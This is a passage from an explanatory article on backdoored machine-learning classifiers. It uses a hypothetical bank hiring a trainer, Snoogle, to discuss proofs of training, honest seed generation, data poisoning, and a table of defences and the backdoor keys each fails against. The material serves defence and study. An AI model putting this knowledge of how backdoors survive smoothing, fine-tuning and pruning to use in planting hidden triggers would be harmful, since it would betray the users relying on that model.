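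If the bank is the model's only user, it could choose the seed itself. Generating the seed jointly is more useful for a public model, whose users may not trust the trainer or one another.

### What a proof of training costs and leaves open

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that proving a model had been trained correctly took considerably more computation than training it, and they hoped the technology would mature.

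A bank could instead hire another company to repeat the training with the same data and seed, then compare the weights. This roughly doubles the cost, and it works only if the two companies don't collude. Different machines also round numbers differently, so the weights may not match exactly even if both companies are honest.

A proof of training is more useful to a client who needs Snoogle's computers than to one who needs its expertise. If Snoogle designs the network, it can build in a signature verifier and then truthfully prove that it trained the network as specified. A proof also doesn't protect against poisoned data, because the correct training algorithm will still learn a backdoor from it.

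Generating the random numbers honestly still limits what someone who poisons the data can achieve. If the architecture and settings are also chosen honestly, then by Kaneko's theorem an attacker who works only through the labels can't plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who uses the key to design training inputs that differ from the backdoor instances used later.

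### Costs and the keys each method defeats

| Defence | Main cost | Keys it can defeat | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | About 1,000 queries per answer for a rough average, and lower accuracy as the noise grows | Signatures hidden in exact values | Error-correcting codes, large triggers, the random-features key and whitelists |
| Fine-tuning | Clean data and some extra training | Many patterns learned from poisoned data | Signature circuits, and rigged first layers that stay fixed |
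| Pruning | Clean data, and up to several points of accuracy | Some patterns learned from poisoned data, and circuits that stay inactive on clean inputs | Backdoors that share neurons with the normal task |
| Random self-reduction | Many queries and an extremely accurate model | Every kind of key | Data without the required structure |
| Verified training with honest random numbers | A proof that takes more work than the training | Rigged random layers, edited weights and circuits added by the trainer | Poisoned data, and networks the attacker designed |

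Someone who downloads a finished model cannot control how it was trained. In most cases they can use only smoothing, fine-tuning and pruning, and none of these reliably removes the keys with the strongest proofs of secrecy.

A bank that is still negotiating with Snoogle is in a better position. It can specify the architecture, data and seed in the contract, screen the data for poisoning, and require either a proof that training followed the contract or a repeat of the training run. If the data are clean and the proof is sound, Snoogle cannot plant a key, although it can still search the finished classifier for ordinary adversarial examples, like anyone else.
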